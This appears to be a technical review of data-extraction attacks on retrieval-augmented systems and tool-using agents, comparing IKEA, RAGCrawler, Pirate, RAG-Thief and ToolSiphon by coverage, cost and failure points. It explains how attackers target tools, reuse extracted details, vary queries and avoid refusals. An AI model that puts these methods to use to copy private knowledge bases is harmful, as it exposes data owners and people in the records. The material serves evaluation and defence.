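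*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced IKEA, which starts from keywords related to the collection's topic and asks an ordinary question about each. After a useful answer, it picks a new keyword that is close in meaning to the answer but as far as possible from the question. When a question or answer closely resembles an earlier one, IKEA restarts from a different keyword, usually avoiding those close to questions that failed.

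RAGCrawler uses its graph of people, things and relations to look for gaps. Suppose it has extracted the fixes for a login fault and a replication fault from a collection of support tickets, but no fix for a storage fault. The graph shows the missing link, so RAGCrawler asks about the storage fault next. It also favours subjects that have enlarged the graph before, and it discards draft questions too similar to ones it has already sent.

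The Pirate attack in *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues) gives each keyword a score. Keywords from newly recovered text start with the highest existing score and lose points when they turn up in text the attack already has. In each round, the attack builds a question from three keywords, usually high-scoring ones, and adds an open request for the retrieved text. It stops on its own when every keyword has a score of zero.

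ToolSiphon has to reach the right tool as well as the right records. It compares the descriptions of the agent's tools to find phrases that fit only the target tool. It then copies short items, such as names, codes and field values, from the answers and includes a few in each new question. The model is more likely to keep short items than long descriptions when it turns the question into tool arguments. When one group of items stops producing new ones, the attack moves to another group.

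### A thousand queries against a thousand documents

The most detailed results come from Yao and colleagues, who ran RAGCrawler, IKEA and RAG-Thief on four collections of 1,000 documents, each drawn from a different public dataset of 5,400 to 171,300 documents. They set the retrieval depth to 10. The table shows coverage at retrieval after 1,000 queries, averaged over four answering models.

| Collection (N = 1,000, k = 10, B = 1,000) | RAGCrawler | IKEA | RAG-Thief |
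|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| Computer science papers | 65% | 50% | 5% |
| Consumer-health documents | 77% | 52% | 9% |
| Patient–doctor dialogues | 76% | 64% | 15% |
| Average | 66.8% | 46.1% | 9.6% |

A thousand queries that each return 10 documents yield 10,000 results, ten times the size of the collection. Drawing that many documents at random would have found more than 99.9% of the collection, but the best attack missed a third of it.

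RAG-Thief's average includes four zeros from GPT-4o-mini, which refused its requests. Without them, the average would be 12.9%, still far below the other two. The answering model also affects attacks that it doesn't refuse outright. On the consumer-health documents, RAGCrawler's coverage ranged from 63.1% with GPT-4o-mini to 84.4% with Command-R. The search was the same in both cases, but RAGCrawler uses the answers to plan its questions, so it has less to work with when the answers reveal less.

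The attacker's choice of model for writing questions made little difference to RAGCrawler. With Llama-3-8B answering, switching the attacker's model to the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B changed RAGCrawler's average coverage from 69.0% to 71.3%. The same switch raised RAG-Thief's coverage from 15.2% to 27.5%. Yao and colleagues suggest that a weaker model strays less from the text when it continues a passage.

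### What each further tenth of the collection costs

In the runs capped at 5,000 queries, Yao and colleagues recorded when each attack passed 50%, 60% and so on. These runs used Llama-3-8B as the answering model, again with N = 1,000 and k = 10.

| Collection and attack | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Coverage at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers, RAGCrawler | 1,107 | 1,972 | 4,040 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | 72.5% |
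| COVID-19 papers, IKEA | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | 19.6% |
| Computer science papers, RAGCrawler | 457 | 776 | 1,163 | 1,784 | 3,330 | 93.6% |
| Computer science papers, IKEA | 493 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | 56.0% |
| Consumer-health documents, RAGCrawler | 200 | 322 | 595 | 1,011 | 1,753 | 97.7% |
| Consumer-health documents, IKEA | 938 | 3,427 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | > 5,000 | 64.0% |
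| Patient–doctor dialogues, RAGCrawler | 209 | 329 | 568 | 983 | 2,434 | 94.1% |
| Patient–doctor dialogues, IKEA | 212 | 345 | 1,231 | 2,925 | > 5,000 | 82.5% |

RAG-Thief reached 50% only on the patient–doctor dialogues, after 3,537 queries. Each entry is a single count with no measure of variation between runs, so small differences mean little.

Whether two attacks look different can depend on the query budget. On the patient–doctor dialogues, IKEA reached 50% after 212 queries and RAGCrawler after 209, so they would have looked equal in a test that stopped at 300 queries. RAGCrawler reached 90% after 2,434 queries, but IKEA never did.

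Subtracting neighbouring entries gives the number of queries needed to recover each further tenth of the collection. The next table shows these differences for RAGCrawler on the consumer-health documents, where it did best. The last column gives the number of queries that random draws would need for the same step.

| Step | Queries used | Queries per new document | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
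| 0 to 50% | 200 | 0.4 | 69 |
| 50 to 60% | 122 | 1.2 | 22 |
| 60 to 70% | 273 | 2.7 | 29 |
| 70 to 80% | 416 | 4.2 | 40 |
| 80 to 90% | 742 | 7.4 | 69 |
| 90 to 97.7% | up to 3,247 | up to 42 | 146 |

Raising recovery from 50% to 60% took 122 queries, while raising it from 80% to 90% took 742, about six times as many, for the same gain of about 100 documents. Those 742 queries filled 7,420 retrieval slots, of which about 1 in 74 held a document the attack hadn't already fetched.

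Random draws would also slow down, needing 22 queries for the earlier step and 69 for the later one, which accounts for about half of the sixfold increase. The rest must come from the remaining documents being harder to reach, or from the attack choosing its questions less well as it goes on. RAGCrawler needed roughly ten times as many queries as random draws at every step between 60% and 90%, but only about three times as many to reach 50%.

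Cost is unlikely to stop an attacker at this scale. Yao and colleagues cite a commercial price of $20 per 1,000 search requests. At that price, the 742 queries cost about $15 and the whole run to 90% costs $35. The last tenth costs about 15 cents a document, compared with less than one cent for the first half. Running the attacker's own model cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per collection.

The COVID-19 papers took many more queries to extract. RAGCrawler needed 865 queries to go from 50% to 60% and 2,068 to go from 60% to 70%. The last 960 queries before the cap added about 25 documents.

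### When an attack stops finding anything

Saturation is clearest for IKEA on the COVID-19 papers, where the last 4,000 queries filled 40,000 retrieval slots but raised coverage only from 16.1% to 19.6%.

On the same collection, RAG-Thief recovered 13.1% after 1,000 queries, less than IKEA, but 29.8% after 5,000. Which attack recovers more therefore depends on the query budget.

IKEA's low plateau seems to depend on where the attack starts, rather than being a fixed property of the collection. When Yao and colleagues removed the phrase naming the topic and let the attack guess it, IKEA's coverage of the COVID-19 papers after 1,000 queries rose from 16.1% to 39.1%, even though the guess was vague. On the computer science papers, the same change cut its coverage from 51.3% to 10.8%. An attack that moves outward from its starting keywords may do well or badly depending on where in the collection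 those keywords fall, so an evaluator who runs IKEA only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a collection.

Saturation was less severe elsewhere. Between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, IKEA recovered another 137 consumer-health documents and 138 patient–doctor dialogues, about one for every 29 queries in each case, compared with 47 on the computer science papers.

### Letting the attack decide when to stop

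Di Maio and colleagues tested their Pirate attack with and without a fixed budget. They built three question-answering systems, each with 1,000 chunks of text, one from patient–doctor conversations, one from Wikipedia and one from biomedical texts. They count rounds instead of queries, and a round can use up to four queries because the attack tries up to four wordings of its request for text. A budget of 300 rounds could therefore mean 300 to 1,200 queries.

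Their results are valuable because they measure coverage on the same runs as both the share of chunks that the search returned at least once and the share that leaked. A chunk counts as leaked if some recovered text matched it with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.5.

| Collection (N = 1,000) | Rounds | Fetched by the search | Leaked in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient–doctor conversations | 300 | 56.3% | 56.2% |
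| | 1,420 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| | 4,305 | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 300 | 34.5% | 20.1% |
| | 353 | 36.8% | 22.3% |
| | 9,805 | 89.8% | 78.8% |
| Biomedical texts | 242 | 28.2% | 23.8% |
| | 300 | 32.9% | 27.4% |
| | 8,155 | 94.3% | 88.8% |

The last row for each collection is the point where the attack stopped by itself. The two measures agree almost perfectly on the patient–doctor conversations but differ by up to 14 points on the Wikipedia passages. Each system had a different answering model, so the larger difference on Wikipedia could come from the model, the texts or both. Either way, coverage at retrieval can closely estimate what the attacker gets in one system and seriously overestimate it in another.

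These curves have the same long tail as RAGCrawler's. On the patient–doctor conversations, the attack found about 306 chunks between rounds 300 and 1,420, or one every 3.7 rounds. It found about 83 more in its last 2,840 rounds, or one every 34 rounds.

RAG-Thief can also stop on its own when it runs out of passages to continue. On the biomedical texts, it stopped after 242 rounds, having fetched 13.8% of the chunks. Pirate had fetched 28.2% by the same round and eventually reached 94.3%, so RAG-Thief's early stop did not mean the collection was safe.

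In Di Maio and colleagues' tests, RAG-Thief fetched 71.0% of the chunks of patient–doctor conversations in 1,420 rounds, compared with 53.0% in 5,000 queries when Yao and colleagues tested it on a sample of the same dataset. The two studies used different samples, search models and attacker models, and Di Maio and colleagues do not give the retrieval depth in their main set-up. Results for a rival attack often depend on who implemented it, which is a reason to be careful with claims that a new method beats an old one by some multiple.

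Pirate also did not always lead at small budgets. On the Wikipedia passages, a fixed list of questions from WikiQA, a public dataset of questions that Wikipedia can answer, extracted 20.6% of the chunks in 300 rounds, slightly more than Pirate's 20.1%. Questions that already suit the collection can apparently do as well as adaptive ones early on.

### An agent with ten tools

Zang and colleagues gave ToolSiphon 200 queries against sources of 200 records, where the agent accessed each source through one of its ten tools. ToolSiphon recovered an average of 74.3% of the records across six datasets when it had descriptions of the other tools, and 66.3% when it had to guess what they were.

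Coverage differed clearly by tool type. With the tool descriptions, it was 82% on the medical consultations (semantic retrieval), 74% on the Chinese statutes (keyword search) and 59% on the marketing emails (database lookup).

The six rival attacks included MEXTRA, which was designed to extract an agent's memory of past conversations. The strongest was a version of IKEA that Zang and colleagues adapted to agents by giving it the same information about the tools. Its recovery rose quickly but flattened after about 50 to 70 queries, so more than half of its budget added little. It ended at 47.0%, or 42.2% without the tool descriptions. ToolSiphon was still finding new records when its budget ran out, so it might have recovered more than 74.3% with more queries.

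The test allowed one query per record, the same ratio as in RAGCrawler's 66.8% result. The two results look similar, but ToolSiphon's counts records found in the answers, while RAGCrawler's counts documents fetched by the search. The retrieval depth of the agent's tools is also unreported, so it is impossible to say which attack used its retrieval slots better.

### Ordinary users' questions

Anyone who uses an agent heavily will see some of its source, so an attack's coverage is more informative when compared with coverage from ordinary use. Zang and colleagues sent three sets of ordinary questions to the agent with the 200 medical consultations. The questions came from a language model, HealthQA (a public set of health questions) and MedQA (a set of expert-level medical questions). The reconstruction score in the table is the combined measure that penalises both gaps and padding.

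| Questions (N = 200) | Budget | Coverage | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 200 | 21% | 6% |
| | 500 | 26% | 13% |
| | 1,000 | 33% | 8% |
| HealthQA | 200 | 24% | 21% |
| | 500 | 34% | 22% |
| | 1,000 | 39% | 16% |
| MedQA | 200 | 41% | 29% |
| | 500 | 45% | 26% |
| | 1,000 | 53% | 21% |
| ToolSiphon, with tool descriptions | 200 | 82% | 84% |

The first 200 MedQA questions recovered 82 records, about one for every 2.4 questions. The next 800 recovered only 24 more, about one for every 33. Ordinary questions recover fewer new records over time because people ask about the same common subjects, and nothing in the process directs them towards records that nobody has asked about.

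The reconstruction score for MedQA fell from 29% to 21% while coverage rose. If the longer run included the earlier answers, the total quality of the matched records could not have fallen much. The combined size of source and copy would then have to have grown by roughly 38% or more. Most of the added text was probably summaries and general advice that matched no new record closely.

For an evaluator, the useful baseline is the 41% coverage that MedQA questions reached with the same budget as the attack. ToolSiphon covered twice as much, so a user with no intention of copying anything could get half of its coverage. ToolSiphon had a larger advantage in how closely the recovered text matched the source, with an average ROUGE-L of 87% compared with 22% for the MedQA answers. Part of that gap may exist because ToolSiphon's questions request detailed evidence from the source and ordinary questions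 don't.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for IKEA and got a similar result. With 256 queries and no defences, IKEA's retrieval efficiency was 0.87 on medical dialogues, 0.67 on questions about the Harry Potter books and 0.61 on Pokémon entries, compared with 0.45, 0.37 and 0.29 for plain questions from a language model. Both sets of queries had the same number of slots to fill, so IKEA found roughly twice as many distinct documents in each collection.

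### High efficiency on a large collection

The IKEA paper also states that its attack extracts over 91% of text chunks. That figure matches its best retrieval efficiency on the medical dialogues, 0.91, which is the share of retrieved documents that were distinct, not the share of the collection extracted. The dataset has about 112,000 rows. If the search covered all of them and returned four documents per query, as in the paper's question-answering tests, 256 queries retrieved 1,024 documents, of which about 930 were distinct, or less than 1% of the collection. With 16 documents per query, the number those tests retrieved before a second model picked the best four, the share would be about 3%.

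High efficiency means little when the budget is this small compared with the collection, since random draws would score above 0.99. The Pokémon collection is a harder test because it has only about 1,270 rows. If each query again returned four documents, IKEA's efficiency of 0.61 means it found about 625 distinct documents. That is 49% of the collection, close to the 55% that random draws would have found at this budget.

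Wang and colleagues report no curve of coverage against queries in their main results, but two of their runs on the medical dialogues allow a rough check. With filters on incoming questions, efficiency was 0.92 after 128 queries and 0.88 after 256. If both figures came from one run, efficiency in its second half would have been 0.84. The decline is small enough to be chance, and one would also expect a small decline from an attack that has barely started on a large collection. It is weak evidence of how IKEA would perform after 5,000 queries.

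### Comparison with random draws

The studies differ in collection size and budget, so their coverage figures are hard to set side by side. The random-draw model offers a common scale. For any measured coverage C after B queries, one can ask how many records each query would have to draw at random to give the same result:

$$k_{\text{match}} = N\left[1-(1-C)^{1/B}\right]$$

If an attack behaved like random drawing, this number would equal the retrieval depth and stay the same at every budget.

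| Attack and source | N | Queries | Coverage | Matching random draw per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGCrawler, consumer-health documents (k = 10) | 1,000 | 200 | 50% | 3.5 |
| | | 1,753 | 90% | 1.3 |
| | | 5,000 | 97.7% | 0.75 |
| RAGCrawler, COVID-19 papers (k = 10) | 1,000 | 1,107 | 50% | 0.63 |
| | | 5,000 | 72.5% | 0.26 |
| IKEA, COVID-19 papers (k = 10) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16.1% | 0.18 |
| | | 5,000 | 19.6% | 0.04 |
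| Pirate, patient–doctor conversations | 1,000 | 300 rounds | 56.3% | 2.8 |
| | | 4,305 rounds | 95.9% | 0.74 |
| ToolSiphon, average of six sources | 200 | 200 | 74.3% | 1.4 |
| MedQA questions, medical consultations | 200 | 200 | 41% | 0.53 |
| | | 1,000 | 53% | 0.15 |

Every value is well below the depth where the depth is known, and the values fall as the budget grows wherever there is more than one budget. The measured curves therefore start lower than the random-draw curve and flatten more.

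They start lower because an attacker cannot draw documents at random. A question returns ten documents about the same thing, and the next question, based on the answer, often returns several of them again. Some queries yield nothing because the model refuses or the question no longer relates to the collection. ToolSiphon's coverage also excludes records that reached the model but did not appear in the answer.

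Recovery also depends on the embedding model that ranks the documents. Yao and colleagues replaced this model and reran RAGCrawler with the same documents, budget and depth (N = 1,000, k = 10, B = 1,000). Coverage of the COVID-19 papers rose from 49.4% to 76.5%, while coverage of the patient–doctor dialogues fell from 80.7% to 72.8%. How hard a record is to reach therefore depends partly on where the embedding model places it relative to other records, so a result may not hold after an operator upgrades the model.

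The stronger flattening is consistent with some records being much easier to reach than others. If queries drew records at random, reaching 90% would take 3.3 times as many queries as reaching 50%, whatever the depth or collection size. For RAGCrawler the ratio was 7.3 on the computer science papers, 8.8 on the consumer-health documents and 11.6 on the patient–doctor dialogues. The uneven model, in which half the records take 90% of the slots, gives a ratio of about 8, within that range.

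## Where queries are wasted between the question and the source

Attacks recover far fewer records than random sampling would with the same number of retrieval slots, so many of their queries must add little or nothing. A query can fail at five points between the attacker's question and the agent's answer, and each type of failure leaves a different trace in the system's logs.

| Point of failure | What happens | What the logs show |
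|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | The model calls a different tool | No call to the target tool |
| Tool argument | The model calls the right tool but shortens a detailed question to a generic phrase | Different questions with nearly the same argument |
| Search | The search returns records that earlier queries already fetched | Good matches, all repeats |
| Topic | The question has drifted outside the collection | Weak matches, or none |
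| Answer | The agent refuses | No search, or a search followed by a refusal |

A black-box attacker can recognise a refusal, but the other four failures often produce an ordinary-looking answer with nothing new in it.

If the failures are independent, the expected number of new records from one query is

$$g = a\,(1-r)\,k\,u$$

where a is the share of queries that reach the target tool, r the share that the agent refuses, k the retrieval depth and u the share of returned records that are new. Vague arguments and drift both lower u. With a = 0.9, r = 0.05, k = 10 and u = 0.1, a query adds 0.86 records on average. Perfect tool choice would raise that to 0.95, while doubling u would raise it to 1.71.

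### The agent calls another tool

Tool descriptions often overlap, so the agent can easily pick the wrong tool. A medical question meant for a store of patient consultations may go to a tool that holds clinical guidelines. An ordinary user would still get a reasonable answer, but an attacker trying to extract the consultations has wasted a query.

ToolSiphon's first component, which we can call tool targeting, tries to prevent this. It splits the target tool's description into short phrases and scores each one higher the closer it is to the full description, and lower the closer it is to any phrase that describes a competing tool. "Medical advice" would score poorly in the example because both tools offer it, while "past consultations" would score well. The highest-scoring phrases then guide the wording of the questions. If the attacker has no descriptions of the other tools, a language model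 invents plausible competitors.

With this component, 98.0% of ToolSiphon's queries called the target tool when the attacker had the other descriptions, and 97.2% did when the attacker had to guess them. At those rates, about four to six queries in a budget of 200 miss the target tool, so tool choice explains very little of what the full attack failed to recover.

Only two of those agents' ten tools were related to the target. Zang and colleagues then raised the number of related tools to nine while keeping the total fixed. Coverage fell in most cases and levelled off at about seven related tools. Adding unrelated tools until the agent had 20 made little difference. For a realistic test, the number of tools that could plausibly answer the same question therefore matters more than the total number of tools.

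The hardest case is a second tool that does exactly the same job with different data. Zang and colleagues replaced the related tools with such tools, each holding 200 records from the target's field and sharing none with the target. The table gives average coverage over the medical consultations, marketing emails and Chinese statutes (N = 200, B = 200).

| Tools with the same function as the target | With tool descriptions | Without |
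|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 65.3% |
| One | 41.7% | 32.7% |
| Two | 22.7% | 16.3% |

If the agent had split its calls evenly, the target would have received half the queries in the second row and a third in the last. Because early queries recover the most, a third of the budget should yield more than a third of the coverage, but the 22.7% in the last row is slightly less than a third of 71.7%. One likely cause is that ToolSiphon builds its questions from earlier answers, so names taken from the wrong tool's records would lead later questions further into the wrong source.

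Whether these queries count as wasted depends on the attacker's aim. As Zang and colleagues point out, someone who wants to copy the service could keep the records from all the equivalent tools. Testers should report whether the target is one source or everything that serves the same purpose.

### The right tool receives a generic argument

After choosing the tool, the model writes the search argument and may drop most of the question. In an example from Zang and colleagues, a detailed description of symptoms becomes the single word "headache". An attacker could send ten carefully varied questions about headaches and get the same few records each time.

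ToolSiphon's second component, evidence feedback, reuses short items from earlier answers, which tend to survive this step. They also lead to parts of the source that a general question would not reach, because each one comes from an actual record or something close to it.

Zang and colleagues tested whether the choice of items mattered by comparing ToolSiphon's items with three alternatives. ToolSiphon's items averaged 60.0% coverage over six settings, compared with 30.0% for random names and terms and 20.0% for items that did not fit the target tool's function. Versions of ToolSiphon's items that a model had elaborated on also averaged 20.0%. The extra meaning should have made the questions more varied, but it seems to have interfered with how the agent wrote its arguments. All four averages are suspiciously round, so only the large gaps between them deserve much weight.

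The tool's arguments also affect how much an attacker can extract. The reconstruction score rose slightly when the tool took three arguments with no type restrictions, probably because the agent had more ways to vary a search. With five arguments, or with strict types, average coverage fell by about seven percentage points. The model has to infer a value for each additional field from the question, and a wrong value can exclude the record the attacker wanted.

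Agents that review their own work may waste fewer queries. Zang and colleagues tried Reflexion, a design in which the agent criticises its attempts and tries again, and found that extraction could be at least as successful as with the standard agent. They suggest the extra attempts give the agent more chances to correct its arguments. If so, a feature that helps ordinary users get better answers would also save the attacker queries.

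### What each repair adds

Zang and colleagues removed the two components to measure their value. Where a table cell has two figures, they are for an attacker with and without descriptions of the other tools, and the averages include both cases.

| Source (N = 200, B = 200) | Neither component | Tool targeting only | Evidence feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations | 24% | 28% / 25% | 63% | 82% / 74% |
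| Marketing emails | 7% | 26% / 28% | 42% | 59% / 54% |
| Chinese statutes | 19% | 38% / 29% | 65% | 74% / 69% |
| Average coverage | 16.7% | 29.0% | 56.7% | 68.7% |

Tool targeting alone adds 12.3 points to the average, and evidence feedback alone adds 40.0. Together they add 52.0, almost exactly the sum, which suggests that they reduce different losses. The gains are less additive for single sources. On the medical consultations, with tool descriptions, the separate gains are 4 and 39 points, but the combined gain is 58. On the statutes, the separate gains are 19 and 46 points, but the combined gain is 55.

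An attack with tool targeting alone reaches the right source but keeps retrieving the same records, because its questions all draw on the same few phrases. An attack with evidence feedback alone reaches much more material, but some of it belongs to other tools. The text it recovered had an average ROUGE-L of only 24%, compared with 80% for the full attack, which combines both components. Zang and colleagues attribute the low quality to items picked up from unintended tools or irrelevant material. The reconstruction score, which penalises such items, averages 38.0% with evidence feedback alone and 71.8% for the full attack.

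Badly targeted queries can extract less than untargeted ones. ToolSiphon treats another tool as a competitor if its description is similar enough to the target's. When Zang and colleagues set that cut-off so high that it excluded relevant competitors, average coverage with tool descriptions fell from 71.7% to 48.0%, below the 56.7% that evidence feedback reached without targeting. Shortening or corrupting the descriptions also reduced coverage, to 53.0% in the worst of four variants. An attack that looks weak in a test may therefore have the wrong settings for that agent.

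### Why database lookup yields least

The marketing emails, one of the two database sources, have the lowest coverage in every column of the table except one, where they are three points ahead of the medical consultations. With tool descriptions, the average reconstruction score was 83.5% for the two semantic sources, 80.5% for the two keyword sources and 64.0% for the two databases. The emails scored 62%, so the Pokémon entries, the other database source, must have scored about 66%, well below any of the other four sources.

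Zang and colleagues say that structured retrieval is more sensitive to the arguments the agent writes, and they found that database results varied most when they changed the agent's model. One possible reason is that a vague phrase such as "recent promotions" would retrieve several emails from a semantic index but may match no field in a table of emails.

The results without either component fit this explanation. With 200 queries, the attack recovered 14 emails, or 7% of the source, compared with 48 medical consultations. It was much better at copying the rows it reached. In the full attack, the recovered emails were on average 95% semantically similar to the originals, the same as the statutes. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur before the tool returns anything, although two databases are a small sample.

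### The search returns records already seen

Even a specific question to the right tool can return records the attacker already has, and how often this happens depends on how the attacker chooses the next question. RAG-Thief's continuations often repeat themselves because the text around a recovered passage tends to be about the same thing. IKEA's keywords give more variety, but different keywords can still lead to similar questions. Yao and colleagues give the example of an attacker repeatedly asking a support portal about the cause of a fault that the attacker already understands.

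RAGCrawler chooses each subject using a graph of everything it has found so far. It scores a subject by how much the graph grew, on average, after earlier questions about it, together with a bonus that shrinks each time the subject is used. Subjects with few links or obvious gaps in the graph also score higher. RAGCrawler can therefore return to a productive subject, but it becomes more likely to choose others as that subject's bonus shrinks.

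Yao and colleagues plotted the fetched documents by meaning. Those from the continuation method followed a narrow path that led away from the centre, those from the keyword method formed a few dense clusters, and those from the map were spread over many clusters. The plot agrees with the coverage results, but it shows only one collection.

### Making questions differ from one another

Many attacks try to move each new question away from the records they have already extracted, but their questions can still resemble each other. Qi and colleagues tested a more direct remedy by making each new question in six attacks differ from all the earlier ones. For the two attacks that compute a target point in the embedding space, they added the distance from earlier questions to the calculation. For the other four, they rejected any draft that was too similar to an earlier question and generated another.

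The table shows retrieval efficiency before and after the change, averaged over four datasets.

| Attack | How it writes queries | Original | With varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | Strings together random word fragments | 20.3% | 25.1% |
| RandomText | Has a model write random sentences | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| RandomEmb | Aims at random points typical of real sentences | 56.9% | 71.8% |
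| DGEA | Aims at points far from records already extracted | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| IKEA | Asks ordinary questions built on keywords | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| CopyBreak | Alternates continuation with new topics | 26.5% | 27.7% |

All six attacks improved, including in a second test where the search dropped weak matches. Qi and colleagues say the gains were largest for RandomEmb and DGEA, which can include the new aim directly in their calculations. The numbers only partly support this, since IKEA gained 11.0 points and DGEA 6.3. IKEA already restarts when a question closely resembles an earlier one, so its large gain suggests this check lets many similar questions through.

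The paper does not state the number of queries behind this table, but it gives a budget of 200 for its comparison of running costs. The efficiencies it lists elsewhere for single datasets are all multiples of 1/600, which would fit 200 queries returning three records each. If the same settings apply here, IKEA's count of distinct records rose from about 147 to 213, and DGEA's from about 365 to 403.

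Six hundred slots is small relative to the full datasets, which have between about 1,300 and 517,000 records. If the search covered all the records, random draws would have had an efficiency of about 95%. The experiment would then cover only the start of an attack and could not show whether varied questions also raise the level at which coverage flattens out.

IKEA's original 24.5% is also far below the 61% to 87% reported in the IKEA paper, which used three of the same four datasets with different search settings and 256 queries. The gain from varied questions might be smaller for a better-tuned version of IKEA.

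All these tests used RAG systems, which pass the question to the search without a model first turning it into tool arguments. An agent that shortens the questions it receives could undo part of the gain, because two questions that differ in their details may lead to the same argument. ToolSiphon's poor results with elaborated items also suggest this.

### RAGCrawler's duplicate filter

RAGCrawler has a similar check. Before sending a question, it compares the draft with every question it has already sent. If the similarity reaches a fixed threshold, it discards the draft, picks another subject from its map and tries again, up to M times. If all M drafts are near-duplicates, it treats that line of exploration as saturated. The attacker can then start again with broad questions or end the run. Discarded drafts use some computing time but no queries.

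A strict filter, which rejects drafts at a low level of similarity, can end a run too soon. Suppose each draft has a probability p of passing, independently of the others. The chance that all M fail is

$$(1-p)^M$$

With M = 5 and p = 0.9, this happens once in 100,000 questions. With p = 0.5, it happens about once in 32, so an attack that stops at the first such failure has a 96% chance of ending within 100 questions. Hundreds of records might still be retrievable when it stops.

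A loose filter wastes queries on near-repeats. If it lets through 200 of them in a run of 1,000 queries, the attack effectively has a budget of 800.

No threshold avoids both problems, because the filter compares questions rather than the records the attacker wants. Questions that differ only in a product name look almost identical but can fetch different database rows, while questions with quite different wording may fetch the same ten documents. A strict filter is therefore likely to do the most harm in sources whose records follow a template, because good questions for those sources follow one too.

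Evaluators should record whether a run ended because it used up its budget or because its filter rejected every draft. In the second case, coverage reflects the filter's settings as much as the collection.

### The question drifts outside the collection

In the support-portal example, one answer attributes a fault to a third-party software package. An attacker using a continuation attack asks about that package next, but the portal doesn't cover it, so the query yields nothing useful.

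Drift is hard to spot in semantic search because the search usually returns k records even for an irrelevant question. Off-topic questions may also retrieve the same records repeatedly. Qi and colleagues attribute RandomToken's low efficiency to this repetition, since its strings of word fragments do not resemble natural language. RandomEmb also generates queries randomly, but it targets the regions of embedding space where real sentences lie, and it was almost three times as efficient.

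A query that fetches weak matches is not necessarily wasted. On medical dialogues, the records fetched for RandomEmb and DGEA mostly had similarity scores near 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak. Yet RandomEmb and DGEA had much higher efficiency on average over the four datasets. To find wasted queries, an evaluator also has to check whether the weak matches were repeats.

A query can also miss its target when the attacker and the system use different embedding models. DGEA calculates its queries with an embedding model. In tests on the Enron emails with three embedding models, Qi and colleagues found that DGEA's efficiency averaged 74% when both sides used the same model and 36% when they did not. IKEA, which writes ordinary questions, scored 35% with the same model and 33% with different ones. A black-box attacker rarely knows which embedding model a system uses, so DGEA's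 lower figure is more realistic, and it is close to IKEA's.

Coverage results from Yao and colleagues suggest that much of RAG-Thief's waste comes from the open request for copied text that it attaches to its queries, rather than from drift in its choice of topic. They ran RAG-Thief against a system that rewrites each question before searching (N = 1,000, k = 10, B = 1,000, with Llama-3-8B answering). Its average coverage rose from 15.2% to 57.9%, higher than IKEA's 46.7% in the same test. Yao and colleagues explain that the rewriting removed the request. The request could have wasted queries by making them all look alike to the search or by provoking refusals, and the coverage figures do not separate these two effects.

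### The agent refuses

A refusal can come before or after the search. A filter on incoming questions stops the query before the system retrieves anything. A model that refuses after the search has already received the records but does not pass them on. The attacker gets nothing either way, but the scores can differ. Yao and colleagues count a refused query as having fetched nothing, while Qi and colleagues set only the answer's score to zero, so records fetched before the refusal can still raise retrieval efficiency.

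Qi and colleagues also report a query success rate, which counts a query as successful if the answer is informative and the search returned at least one record the attacker wanted. The rate is useful for measuring how many queries are lost to refusals and misses, but it doesn't detect repetition, so an attack could fetch the same record 200 times and have a perfect success rate.

Refusals depend largely on how openly a query asks for the stored text. Qi and colleagues compared four ways of asking a model to copy that text. Telling the model to disregard its instructions had the lowest success rate because it often triggered the model's safety training. The IKEA attack asks ordinary questions, which were rarely refused, but the model's answers paraphrased the text. An attacker who uses such questions may need further queries to recover the exact wording.

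RAGCrawler lowers a subject's score after a refusal or an empty answer, so it becomes less likely to use another query on that subject. The Pirate attack instead tries another wording, so each failure can use up a further query.

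## How the choice of retrieval window changes the yield per query

Even a query that reaches the right tool and gets a full answer adds only a limited number of records. Two settings affect that number. One is the evidence window (w), which is how many items from earlier answers the attacker puts into the next question, and the other is the retrieval depth (k) of the system's search. They are easy to confuse, partly because Zang and colleagues call w a "retrieval window", although its items come from the attacker's own notes and not from the knowledge source.

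### How ToolSiphon stores and reuses its findings

After each answer, a language model on the attacker's side copies out exactly the short items that relate to the target tool's purpose. ToolSiphon adds any that aren't already in its memory, treating equivalent forms of an item as the same. The memory is an ordered list, so items from one answer are probably next to each other.

For each new question, ToolSiphon takes w items (three by default) from one position in the list. A model then writes a question that contains all of them word for word and fits the target tool. In the paper's medical example, one question about a single patient contains "interstitial cystitis", "pelvic pain" and "bladder diary". The memory starts empty, so the first questions rely only on the phrases that describe the tool.

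The window's position depends on how much of the latest answer was new. If $F_t$ is the set of items in answer number t, and $N_t$ the subset that the memory did not already hold, the discovery gain is

$$\eta_t = \frac{|N_t|}{\max(1, |F_t|)}$$

If six of the eight items in an answer are new, the gain is 0.75, and ToolSiphon favours that part of the list. If only one is new, the gain is 0.125, and ToolSiphon switches to other items. The paper doesn't state how far the window moves or how low the gain must fall before it moves.

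The gain only roughly indicates what is left in the source because it counts items, not records. A new record about a familiar illness may contain few new items, while a second answer about a known record may add details that the first omitted. The attack can therefore leave an area that still has unseen records, or stay too long on one record. Refusals could also drive the attack away from a productive area, because a refusal contains no items and so has the same zero gain as an answer that only repeats known material.

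### One, three or five items

Zang and colleagues tested windows of one, three and five items on one source for each type of tool. The table shows coverage first for an attacker who has descriptions of the agent's other tools, then for one who does not.

| Source (N = 200, B = 200) | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations (semantic retrieval) | 67% / 61% | 82% / 74% | 76% / 71% |
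| Marketing emails (database lookup) | 48% / 43% | 59% / 53% | 55% / 51% |
| Chinese statutes (keyword search) | 62% / 55% | 74% / 69% | 69% / 67% |
| Average | 59.0% / 53.0% | 71.7% / 65.3% | 66.7% / 63.0% |

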